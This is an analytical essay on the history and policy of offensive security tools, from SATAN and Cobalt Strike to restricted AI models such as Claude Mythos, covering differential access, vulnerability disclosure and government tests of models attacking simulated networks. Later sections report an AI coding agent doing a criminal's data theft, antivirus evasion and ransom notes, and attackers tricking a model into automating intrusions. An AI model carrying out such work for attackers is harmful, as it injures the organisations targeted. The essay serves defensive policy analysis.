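Outside government, the dispute has been about whether to publish attack tools at all. It became national news in the United States in spring 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema announced that they would give away SATAN, a program that probed a network and listed its weaknesses. One analyst compared this to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Donn Parker, a veteran security expert, made the comparison with rocket launchers instead and predicted that the internet would be wrecked. These remarks appear in Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a retrospective sponsored by a free-speech organisation.

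Farmer lost his job over SATAN. In *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014), he says that a vice president and lawyers at his employer, Silicon Graphics, told him he could turn the tool into a company product, release it only to the company's customers, drop it or leave.

More than 10,000 people downloaded SATAN within weeks, but the disaster never came, partly because the program contained very little that was new. As The Independent reported at the time, others had already published every flaw SATAN looked for, though only dedicated administrators knew where to find the details. The program also explained how to repair each flaw. Withholding it would not have kept it from criminals, because the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen a copy.

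Farmer was also wrong to expect that administrators would fix weaknesses once they could see them. When he used SATAN to survey thousands of websites in 1996, he found plenty of unrepaired flaws. Pessimists Archive compares the 1995 panic with the reaction to Claude Mythos, but the comparison is loose because Mythos, unlike SATAN, finds flaws that nobody knew about.

Metasploit, which HD Moore released in October 2003, went further by including working exploits, 11 in the first version. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that most exploit code then in circulation lacked basic information and was useless for professional work. He put it into a standard form that both testers and attackers could rely on. In *Portrait*, a profile on the website Linux.com, he said that many system administrators would consider him more useful to attackers, but that nearly anyone who tested systems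 for a living would argue the opposite. He believed that publishing exploits would always benefit defenders in the long term.

People who agree with Moore say that testers need up-to-date tools and that newcomers need something to learn from. Testers can also use a working exploit to persuade a sceptical manager that a flaw is real. Opponents say that free tools save attackers the work of developing their own. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, wrote that after years of argument there was very little evidence for either view. He compared malware with published code and found that more and more attackers were building on that code.

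In Kenna Security's data, attacks came 98 days earlier on average when somebody published exploit code before a patch existed than when the patch came first. Organisations also took longer to repair those flaws, averaging 63 days in the first year, against 53 when the patch came first. Attackers exploited one in five of the flaws that had public exploit code, compared with about one in 39 of the others.

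The last comparison probably overstates the effect of publishing, because people write exploit code for flaws that attackers would want to use anyway. The finding about timing is more persuasive, and it supports waiting for the patch before publishing rather than never publishing. Kenna, which commissioned the analysis, sells patch management, so it has a commercial interest in the subject but no obvious interest in this particular result.

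### Cobalt Strike in criminal hands

Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, is used to test how well a company would cope with an intruder. The company hires testers, who install a small program called Beacon on one machine, see how far they can get from there, and find out whether the security staff notice. Its makers charged for Cobalt Strike and vetted the buyers, which Moore did not do with Metasploit.

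Vetting did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals for long, because anyone who cracked one copy could make unlimited copies. According to the National Crime Agency, the British police body for organised crime, illegal copies had been the "go-to" tool for building an attack since the mid-2010s. Official versions came with guides and training videos, which helped testers but also let criminals get started with little skill or money.

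Proofpoint counted 161 per cent more attacks using Cobalt Strike in 2020 than in 2019, but would not give absolute numbers, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals are deploying legit security tools far more than before, researchers conclude*. Recorded Future (2021), a threat intelligence company, cites Cisco's security researchers, who found that Cobalt Strike was used in 66 per cent of ransomware attacks in the last quarter of 2020.

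Cobalt Strike's current owner, Fortra, joined Microsoft and a health-sector security group in legal and technical action against cracked copies only in April 2023, eleven years after the tool's release. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) described the action as broader and more complex than the company's earlier operations. In June 2024 the National Crime Agency led an international operation against 690 addresses hosting illegal copies in 27 countries, and within a week it and its partners had taken down 593 of them. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years.

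Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) offers a check by a company that doesn't own the product. Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, investigates break-ins, and it recorded how often it came across Beacon:

| Year | Share of Mandiant's investigations with Beacon |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% |
| 2021 | 28% |
| 2022 | 15% |
| 2023 | 10% |
| 2024 | 5% |
| 2025 | 2% |

Half of the fall took place in 2022, before either crackdown, so something else must have started it. Defenders may have got better at spotting the tool. When thousands of criminals use the same program, a security company that learns to recognise it can block all of them, and in November 2022 Google published 165 detection rules for Cobalt Strike. The figure fell further after the police acted, from 5 to 2 per cent, which is consistent with Fortra's account but does not prove it.

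Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), which counts the servers used to control tools of this kind, is less encouraging. Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of them in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that drop came from Recorded Future tracking more tools than before, and the shares of rivals such as RedGuard and Supershell grew. Some of the servers counted belong to legitimate testers.

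None of these sources measures whether fewer people became victims. A fall in the use of one program is weak evidence of a fall in crime, because ransomware groups can switch to another tool or use the administrative software already on a victim's network, which is harder to detect. Switching takes time, though, and the police operation may have been worthwhile for that alone.

Nobody has measured the benefits of Cobalt Strike either, because, as with deterred terrorist attacks, the attacks it helped to prevent leave no record. The figures above show that vetting customers cannot contain software that each customer can copy, but they don't show that the world would be safer without the tool. Similarly, an AI company can cut off a user of a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights it has released. The old dispute now also covers what happens when published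 attack tools become training data for AI models, a question IBM has discussed.

### OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or broken inputs until one makes it crash. A crash often points to a flaw that an attacker could use. Google began continuously fuzzing open-source projects in December 2016, under the name OSS-Fuzz.

A project's maintainers supply small test programs, and Google runs them on its own machines. When an input causes a crash, the maintainers get a report with details of the crash, its severity and the range of recent changes that introduced the bug. The report stays private for 90 days or until they fix the problem.

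After five months, OSS-Fuzz was trying 10 trillion inputs a day. By then it had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017), and 264 of the bugs were potential vulnerabilities. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) gives later totals of over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs found and fixed across more than 1,000 projects.

*Raise or Check?* (2026) summarises several teams' research on how quickly OSS-Fuzz finds bugs and maintainers fix them. One team found that maintainers fixed bugs a median of about two days after OSS-Fuzz detected them, but a median of 324 days after the bugs were introduced. Another found that 77 per cent of the bugs were recent. A third found that the service catches most regressions, which are bugs that a change introduces into working code, within a week. The 324-day median is somewhat surprising given the other two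 findings. Presumably it reflects older flaws in parts of a program that nobody had written a test for.

With OSS-Fuzz, the long delay is in finding bugs, so better tools for finding them would do some good. This differs from the earlier patching calculation, where a better tool was no use because maintainers could not keep up with the flaws the first one found. AI has already helped to find bugs. In November 2024, Google reported that tests written by a language model had uncovered 26 more vulnerabilities, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades.

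The repairs are probably fast in large part because of the reports maintainers receive. A report that includes the input that caused the crash is easy to check, and if last week's changes introduced the bug, the programmer who wrote them still remembers them. If he fixes it before the next release, most users never receive the flaw and don't need to install a patch. By contrast, the flaw that EternalBlue exploited was already on hundreds of millions of computers when Microsoft fixed it.

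The gain in security is smaller than the totals suggest. Many of the bugs can crash a program or exhaust its memory but can't expose anyone's data. Attackers can also run fuzzers, since the software is free and the code is public. But Google tests more than most attackers can afford to, and it starts as soon as the code changes.

### DARPA's two contests

DARPA has twice held contests to test how much of this work machines can do alone. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in August 2016, seven automated systems attacked one another's programs while defending their own, and lost points if their repairs broke a program or slowed it down. They worked on compiled code, which computers run but people find very hard to read. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that the machines exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs.

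DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025, with $29.5 million in prizes and help from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper. The systems now worked on the source code of large, real programs instead of attacking one another, as *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) explains. Organisers built the contest on OSS-Fuzz's framework and gave points for both finding and patching flaws, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). To score for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. Its makers could not step in once the system was running.

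The finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent at the semifinal a year before. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. That is far less than a specialist's wages, but an attacker can afford it as easily as a maintainer can.

The two contests can't be used to measure what AI added between 2016 and 2025, because the later systems had source code as well as language models, and the scoring had changed. Having source code makes flaws much easier to find and repair.

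All seven finalists in the contest published their systems, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders could hardly use any of them, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that had existed only for the competition. Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in 8 projects. *SoK* (2026), written with full access to the competition data, likewise describes a persistent gap between what the techniques can do and how reliably the systems work. Ordinary engineering could close much of this gap without a stronger model.

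### Why the outcomes differed

| | EternalBlue | Cobalt Strike | OSS-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled it | The NSA, until the theft | Paying customers, then anyone with a cracked copy | Google, on its own servers |
| Who learned of the weakness | Only the NSA and its partners | The company under test | The maintainers |
| Who could repair it | Microsoft, which did not know for over five years | The company under test, for its own network | The maintainers, for every user |

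OSS-Fuzz also keeps flaws secret, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference. OSS-Fuzz withholds them from the public for up to 90 days while the maintainers work on fixes, whereas the NSA spent years withholding its flaw from Microsoft, the one organisation that could repair it.

A stolen vulnerability also does less harm if it is fixed quickly. OSS-Fuzz has found about four vulnerabilities a day on average. If each stayed open for two days, a thief who copied Google's list would get about eight usable flaws, most of which would be useless by the end of the week. Some repairs take much longer, so the real list would be longer too. The EternalBlue exploit still worked after more than five years. Guarding flaws well therefore matters most for an agency that stockpiles them, and less for Google, which passes them on to be fixed.

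Access to open-source code gives defenders little advantage, because attackers can read it too, but attackers can't normally change it for everybody. A maintainer who receives a report can fix the flaw in the original code, whereas a company that hires testers can often only protect itself, and must wait for the manufacturer if the flaw is in software it bought. People trusted to change the code can also misuse that power. In 2023 a contributor who was preparing to hide a back door in the compression library XZ Utils had OSS-Fuzz's settings for the project changed, apparently so that the tests would not reveal it.

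The route to repair looks like the most important difference, but three cases can't establish that, especially since they differ in other ways. EternalBlue was a ready-to-use exploit for one of the most widely used programs, and Cobalt Strike is a kit for exploring a network after a break-in. OSS-Fuzz produces crashes, and somebody still has to work out how to turn a crash into an attack, so its good record may come partly from its limits. A system that found the same flaws and also wrote the exploits would be more dangerous in the wrong hands, even if Google ran it the same way.

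## Project Glasswing: giving defenders a restricted model first

Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws, as OSS-Fuzz does, and also writes working exploits for them. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic kept the model on its own servers and chose who could use it. Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners and promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

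### From 50 partners to three tiers of access

Press reports suggest that the restriction failed on the first day. *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, in The Next Web, reported that a small group on the chat service Discord reached the model by guessing its web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group based its guess partly on information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group still had access about two weeks later, but had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

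Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems and had found no effect on its own core systems. This statement did not confirm the report. If the reports are right, the group could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. Someone who stole the model's parameters could have kept using it indefinitely.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. Many came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

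A week later the company launched two more models of the same class. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards blocked dual-use security work. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, went only to approved organisations. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, and that Fable 5 might turn away some legitimate security work. (A US government order interrupted access to both models in June, which a later section covers.)

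In August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't give the model instructions of their own. In October the company set up three tiers of direct access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

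| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

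The existing Glasswing partners moved to the Specialized tier.

### Differential access at two companies

These arrangements are a form of differential access, in which a developer gives a dual-use capability first to people who will probably use it for defence. The developer can vary who gets access, which tasks they may request, and whether they use the model directly or only receive finished results. All of this requires the developer to keep the model on servers it controls.

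OpenAI runs a similar system. It offered GPT-5.5 to the general public with safeguards, which it relaxes for people approved under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for code that demonstrates a published flaw, which a defender might use to check that a patch works. The ordinary model flags or declines the request and refers the user to the programme. CyberScoop reported that in April OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version adapted for security work, to users who passed identity checks.

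Daybreak, OpenAI's counterpart to Glasswing, is an effort to use its models to find and repair software flaws. In June OpenAI expanded it with a programme for security companies, a repair initiative called Patch the Planet, and the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The new model scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can trigger known flaws, against 81.8 per cent for ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is small, so an approved user probably gains more from the looser restrictions than from any extra skill.

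By the autumn the two companies' policies looked similar. They had differed mainly in the spring, when Anthropic withheld its model from the public for two months while OpenAI relied on safeguards.

Differential access also makes AI companies gatekeepers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Under the October rules, Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has made decisions slower. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must show, among other things, that it registered as a business at least a year ago. Such rules do little damage while attackers have nothing comparable, but much more once attackers can download an equivalent model without applying.

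### What happened to the flaws

Besides supplying its partners, Anthropic ran its own search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results, which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | A model identified a possible flaw |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | An outside security firm examined it |
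| Confirmed | 6,009 | The firm judged it to be real |
| Reported | 5,087 | The maintainers received a report |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainers replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers released a fix |

Not all the reported findings had been confirmed first. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some may be false alarms. Only the other 1,862 had first gone through an outside firm. More than 4,000 confirmed findings therefore did not reach maintainers by this route. Some of these duplicate known flaws or describe bugs that nobody is likely to fix, both of which count as "confirmed". But Anthropic says that many real flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

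In a mailing-list message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, the programmer Alan Coopersmith (2026) noted 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects as of 22 May. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6 per cent. By November they had patched 12 per cent of a much longer list.

The share doubled, but the pace of repair did not increase. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's late-August figure as 421 patches. This means maintainers made about 3.4 patches a day from May to August and 3.1 a day from then until November. The number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day over the whole period. At the same pace of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to deal with the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more.

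In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the company may miss their patches. And the reports were going to maintainers who already had too many to handle. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

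The first reason no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches released by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports have since turned out to be duplicates, and others may have been wrong, so the true share of neglected flaws could be lower. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it doesn't help estimate how long the others will take.

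A released patch still has to reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but a company that built the old version into a product has to adopt the new one and send out an update, and the product's owner has to install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release the fix, and warns that the fix may not be widely installed.

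The totals also leave out the flaws that partners found in their own software, where the record looks better. By late May the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

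A company with paid staff can repair its own code without waiting for volunteers, but there is no total for patches across all the partners. The 12 per cent is therefore best read as the repair rate for open-source flaws that outsiders report.

### Can outsiders check the numbers?

The security writer Bruce Schneier criticised the project from the start, calling it "very much a PR play" while agreeing that the danger was real and urgent (Schneier, 2026, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*). After the May figures came out, he objected that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed wrong, and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

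Anthropic had already partly answered this. It withholds technical details until users have had time to install a fix, because the details would help attackers. In the meantime it publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but if Anthropic later changes a single word of the description, the hash no longer matches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how outsiders can check the hash once the company reveals the finding. The page also says the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because Anthropic had found many duplicates and stopped counting them.

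The hashes show that Anthropic wrote down a particular finding and didn't alter it afterwards, but outsiders can't judge whether the flaw was real or serious until the details are published.

Garrity, of the vulnerability information company VulnCheck, reviewed the findings Anthropic had revealed by late August. The overall count listed 421 flaws as patched, but the detailed list marked only 202 as fixed. Maintainers had already fixed 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

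Some of these differences may have innocent explanations, such as one list being updated later than the other. But Schneier's complaint has some force here. Keeping unpatched flaws secret protects users from attackers, but Anthropic could publish consistent totals without putting anyone at risk. The ratings matter too, because the "high or critical" figures from May included some flaws that only the model had rated.

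### Did the work need a new frontier model?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had seen little difference between the two models were often looking at results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

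The gain in finding flaws was much less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities published in software from 21 prominent organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. In a later count covering more software, Epoch AI found that the June total was over 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. But spending on the search rose at the same time, through Anthropic's credits and OpenAI's Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

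Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is one of the better tests because many people and several AI tools had already searched it. Mythos Preview produced five findings. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced kinds of flaws than earlier tools had. A single well-searched program isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that the older tools had left little for a better model to find.

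AISLE, a start-up that sells AI security tools, tested small, cheap open-weight models on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that the models recovered much of the same analysis, and concludes that expertise built into the surrounding system matters more than the model. Schneier cited these tests as evidence that older models could do the same work.

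A commenter on Schneier's April post objected that the small models had been told where to look, and that they often reported flaws in code that was already fixed. That is a serious limitation. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and 10 of them contain a flaw. A model that flags nine of those ten, but also a fifth of the sound functions, would produce 1,998 false reports. A person would have to check more than 200 reports for each real flaw. If the model flagged only one sound function in a thousand, there would be about 10 false reports.

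Epoch AI thinks Mythos probably helps defenders most here. The model can test a suspected flaw by trying to write an exploit for it, so it produces fewer false alarms, but exploit writing is also the skill attackers most want. Epoch AI also says Mythos judges severity better than earlier models, though Garrity found that it still exaggerates. Since checking takes up so much of the available labour, cleaner reports may be worth more than additional ones.

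Other tests used models between AISLE's small ones and Mythos. Aspen Digital describes how the security engineer Niels Provos replicated findings like those of Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both already on sale. He ran them inside a harness, software that lets a model run code, keep notes and carry out long tasks. AISLE says it matched Anthropic's three published vulnerabilities in one release cycle of the FreeBSD operating system, after FreeBSD had fixed the flaws from the launch announcement. AISLE has an obvious interest in saying so, but anyone can check the public record it cites.

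In the first three weeks of Claude Security's public trial, customers also used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many patches as open-source maintainers had released for Anthropic's reports by November. Nobody has published an independent check of how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were, and they may well have been easier to deal with than flaws in well-tested software. Still, much of the defensive work available in 2026 seems not to have needed a restricted model.

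### How long the head start lasted

On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The best outside measurements come from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests how well models attack simulated company networks. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was monitoring it for intruders.

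Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, its closest rival, was quite short. AISI had estimated in February that the length of the security tasks a leading model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly beat that trend. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones". Epoch AI's results suggest, however, that Anthropic's lead lasted longer in exploit-writing.

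Attackers have more use for open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put these models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best of them, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness. On long attacks, it only matched one from almost seven months earlier.

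Copies can also be very cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task to run Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 to run the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang targeting thousands of victims would save a lot of money at the lower price.

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the frontier. It completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, it never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting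 these tasks.

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matches Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old one. It is the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

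The parameters became available about five months after Mythos 5 launched and seven months after Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 only modestly better than the Preview, so seven months is a reasonable estimate of the head start that Glasswing gave defenders against anyone able to download a model. Alex Stamos's April guess of about six months was close, but he was talking about finding bugs, while AISI's result concerns attacks on networks. Open-weight models may have caught up in the two skills at different times. Anthropic's forecast was about "many" companies, and two rivals are too few to confirm it.

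More capable models had appeared by then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a much better protected network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Defenders with access to the newest models therefore still have an advantage over most attackers. But the flaws that Mythos found in April remain a danger unless they are properly patched, because somebody with a model of similar skill can now search the same public code for them.

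### Using Mythos and building the next model sooner

Mozilla's 271 repairs and the results of the AI Cyber Challenge support using a powerful model once it exists, but they don't show that the next one should be built sooner. Building Mythos earlier would have given defenders a longer head start only if Kimi K3.1 Pro had still arrived in November.

AISI's measurements give some reason to doubt that it would have. If open-weight developers had been improving on a fixed timetable, they should have fallen further behind when the closed models jumped ahead in the spring. AISI warned in July that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether they could reproduce the jump, but they did so within about five months of Mythos 5, inside the range AISI had measured before. So they sped up along with the leaders, perhaps by copying them, or perhaps because everyone was improving by similar methods.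 This is only one episode, but if the pattern holds, faster progress by the leaders gives both defenders and attackers new capabilities sooner.

The case gives more support to the earlier claim that if a careful developer declines to build such a tool, somebody else will. GPT-5.5 came close to matching Anthropic's model in the same month. But much of the benefit came from Anthropic's decision to hold the model back and organise its partners, which did not depend on finishing the model sooner.

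The open-weight results also strengthen the argument for an American lead over China. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 was Chinese, and ransomware gangs can download it. A longer lead over Moonshot, whether from guarding secrets or from faster research, would have given defenders more time.

As in the earlier protection arithmetic, more time would have helped only to the extent that people could use it to fix flaws. Anthropic said in May that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. A successor to Mythos that wrote better patches might reduce that work, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches. But Claude Security still requires a person to approve each patch, and nobody has yet shown that a stronger model would shorten the queue of open-source flaws.

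Nearly all the support Anthropic offered was credits for its models, including a $35 million fund for securing open-source software that it added in August. The maintainers who had asked the company to slow down had too few people to review reports, and a model better at finding flaws would have meant more reports.

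## Criminal use of AI agents and whether ordinary security is enough

The best-documented case of a criminal using an AI agent dates from the summer of 2025, well before the release of Mythos. According to Anthropic's threat report of August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. They included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

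Claude Code did work that a gang would normally divide among several people. It scanned thousands of remote-access connections for weak ones, collected passwords, hid hacking tools from antivirus software and copied files. It then used the victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to about $500,000.

Anthropic could read both the extortionist's instructions and the model's responses, so there is little doubt about what the AI did. Nobody knows how much the extortionist could have done without it. A second case in the same report is better evidence of uplift, because someone who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy apparently couldn't have made the encryption work without Claude. But an AI company can only report crimes committed on its own service. If a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private machine,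 the model's developer can't see how it is used.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, distinguishes AI-assisted crime from state operations, such as the one in which Chinese hackers tricked Claude into automating attacks on major American companies.

In complaints to the FBI, criminals have used AI mainly for fraud. Rankiteo's *FBI Flags Cybercrime Losses Hit $20.87 Billion As AI Fuels Online Fraud* reports that the bureau received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported cybercrime losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, because many victims can't tell that a voice or a picture is fake. A model that finds software flaws would not help someone who has sent their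 savings to a fake investment fund.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program that lets an AI model run ordinary security-testing tools by itself. Like Cobalt Strike, it was meant for authorised tests, but attackers were misusing it within weeks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that ARTEX was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but a search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels. About 90 per cent of them first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, so the total does not measure criminal use alone.

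Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), organisations in several sectors had reported attacks using ARTEX and similar programs, which attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Faisal (2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*) writes that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruder a foothold for later.

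These programs are noisy and easy to detect on a network, so the NCSC has fairly good grounds for saying that AI was involved. But it published no count, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise was. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that on 3 November experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. That is compatible with the rise the NCSC reported if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses rather than the new ones, which is what the NCSC went on to describe.

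The FBI's warning of 5 December has no count of incidents either. It dates AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world to at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that it also does not say who was responsible. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. (The FBI calls the campaigns "SI-enabled", because an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The name is rather grand for a free testing kit, and people still choose its targets and supervise it.)

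None of these sources separates criminals from states, and the FBI has said both use ARTEX. For critical infrastructure, criminals may be the smaller part of the problem. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting such infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about three-quarters had links to states.

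### Two warnings from the same agency

In its November warning, the NCSC said that attackers were using no new weaknesses, that AI tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, and that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It could find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

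Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, seems to disagree. Threatbeat reports that he told a security company's conference that AI had given many criminal groups "nation-state-type capabilities". But he was talking mainly about scale. A leading state operation can put 100 people on one target for a year, and an agent that works all night gives a small gang some of that labour but no new techniques.

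A week after its November warning, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It was responding to AISI's test of OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. AISI worked on the network for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many of the usual security recommendations and contained no deliberate way in.

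| Model | Simulated network | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones, small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

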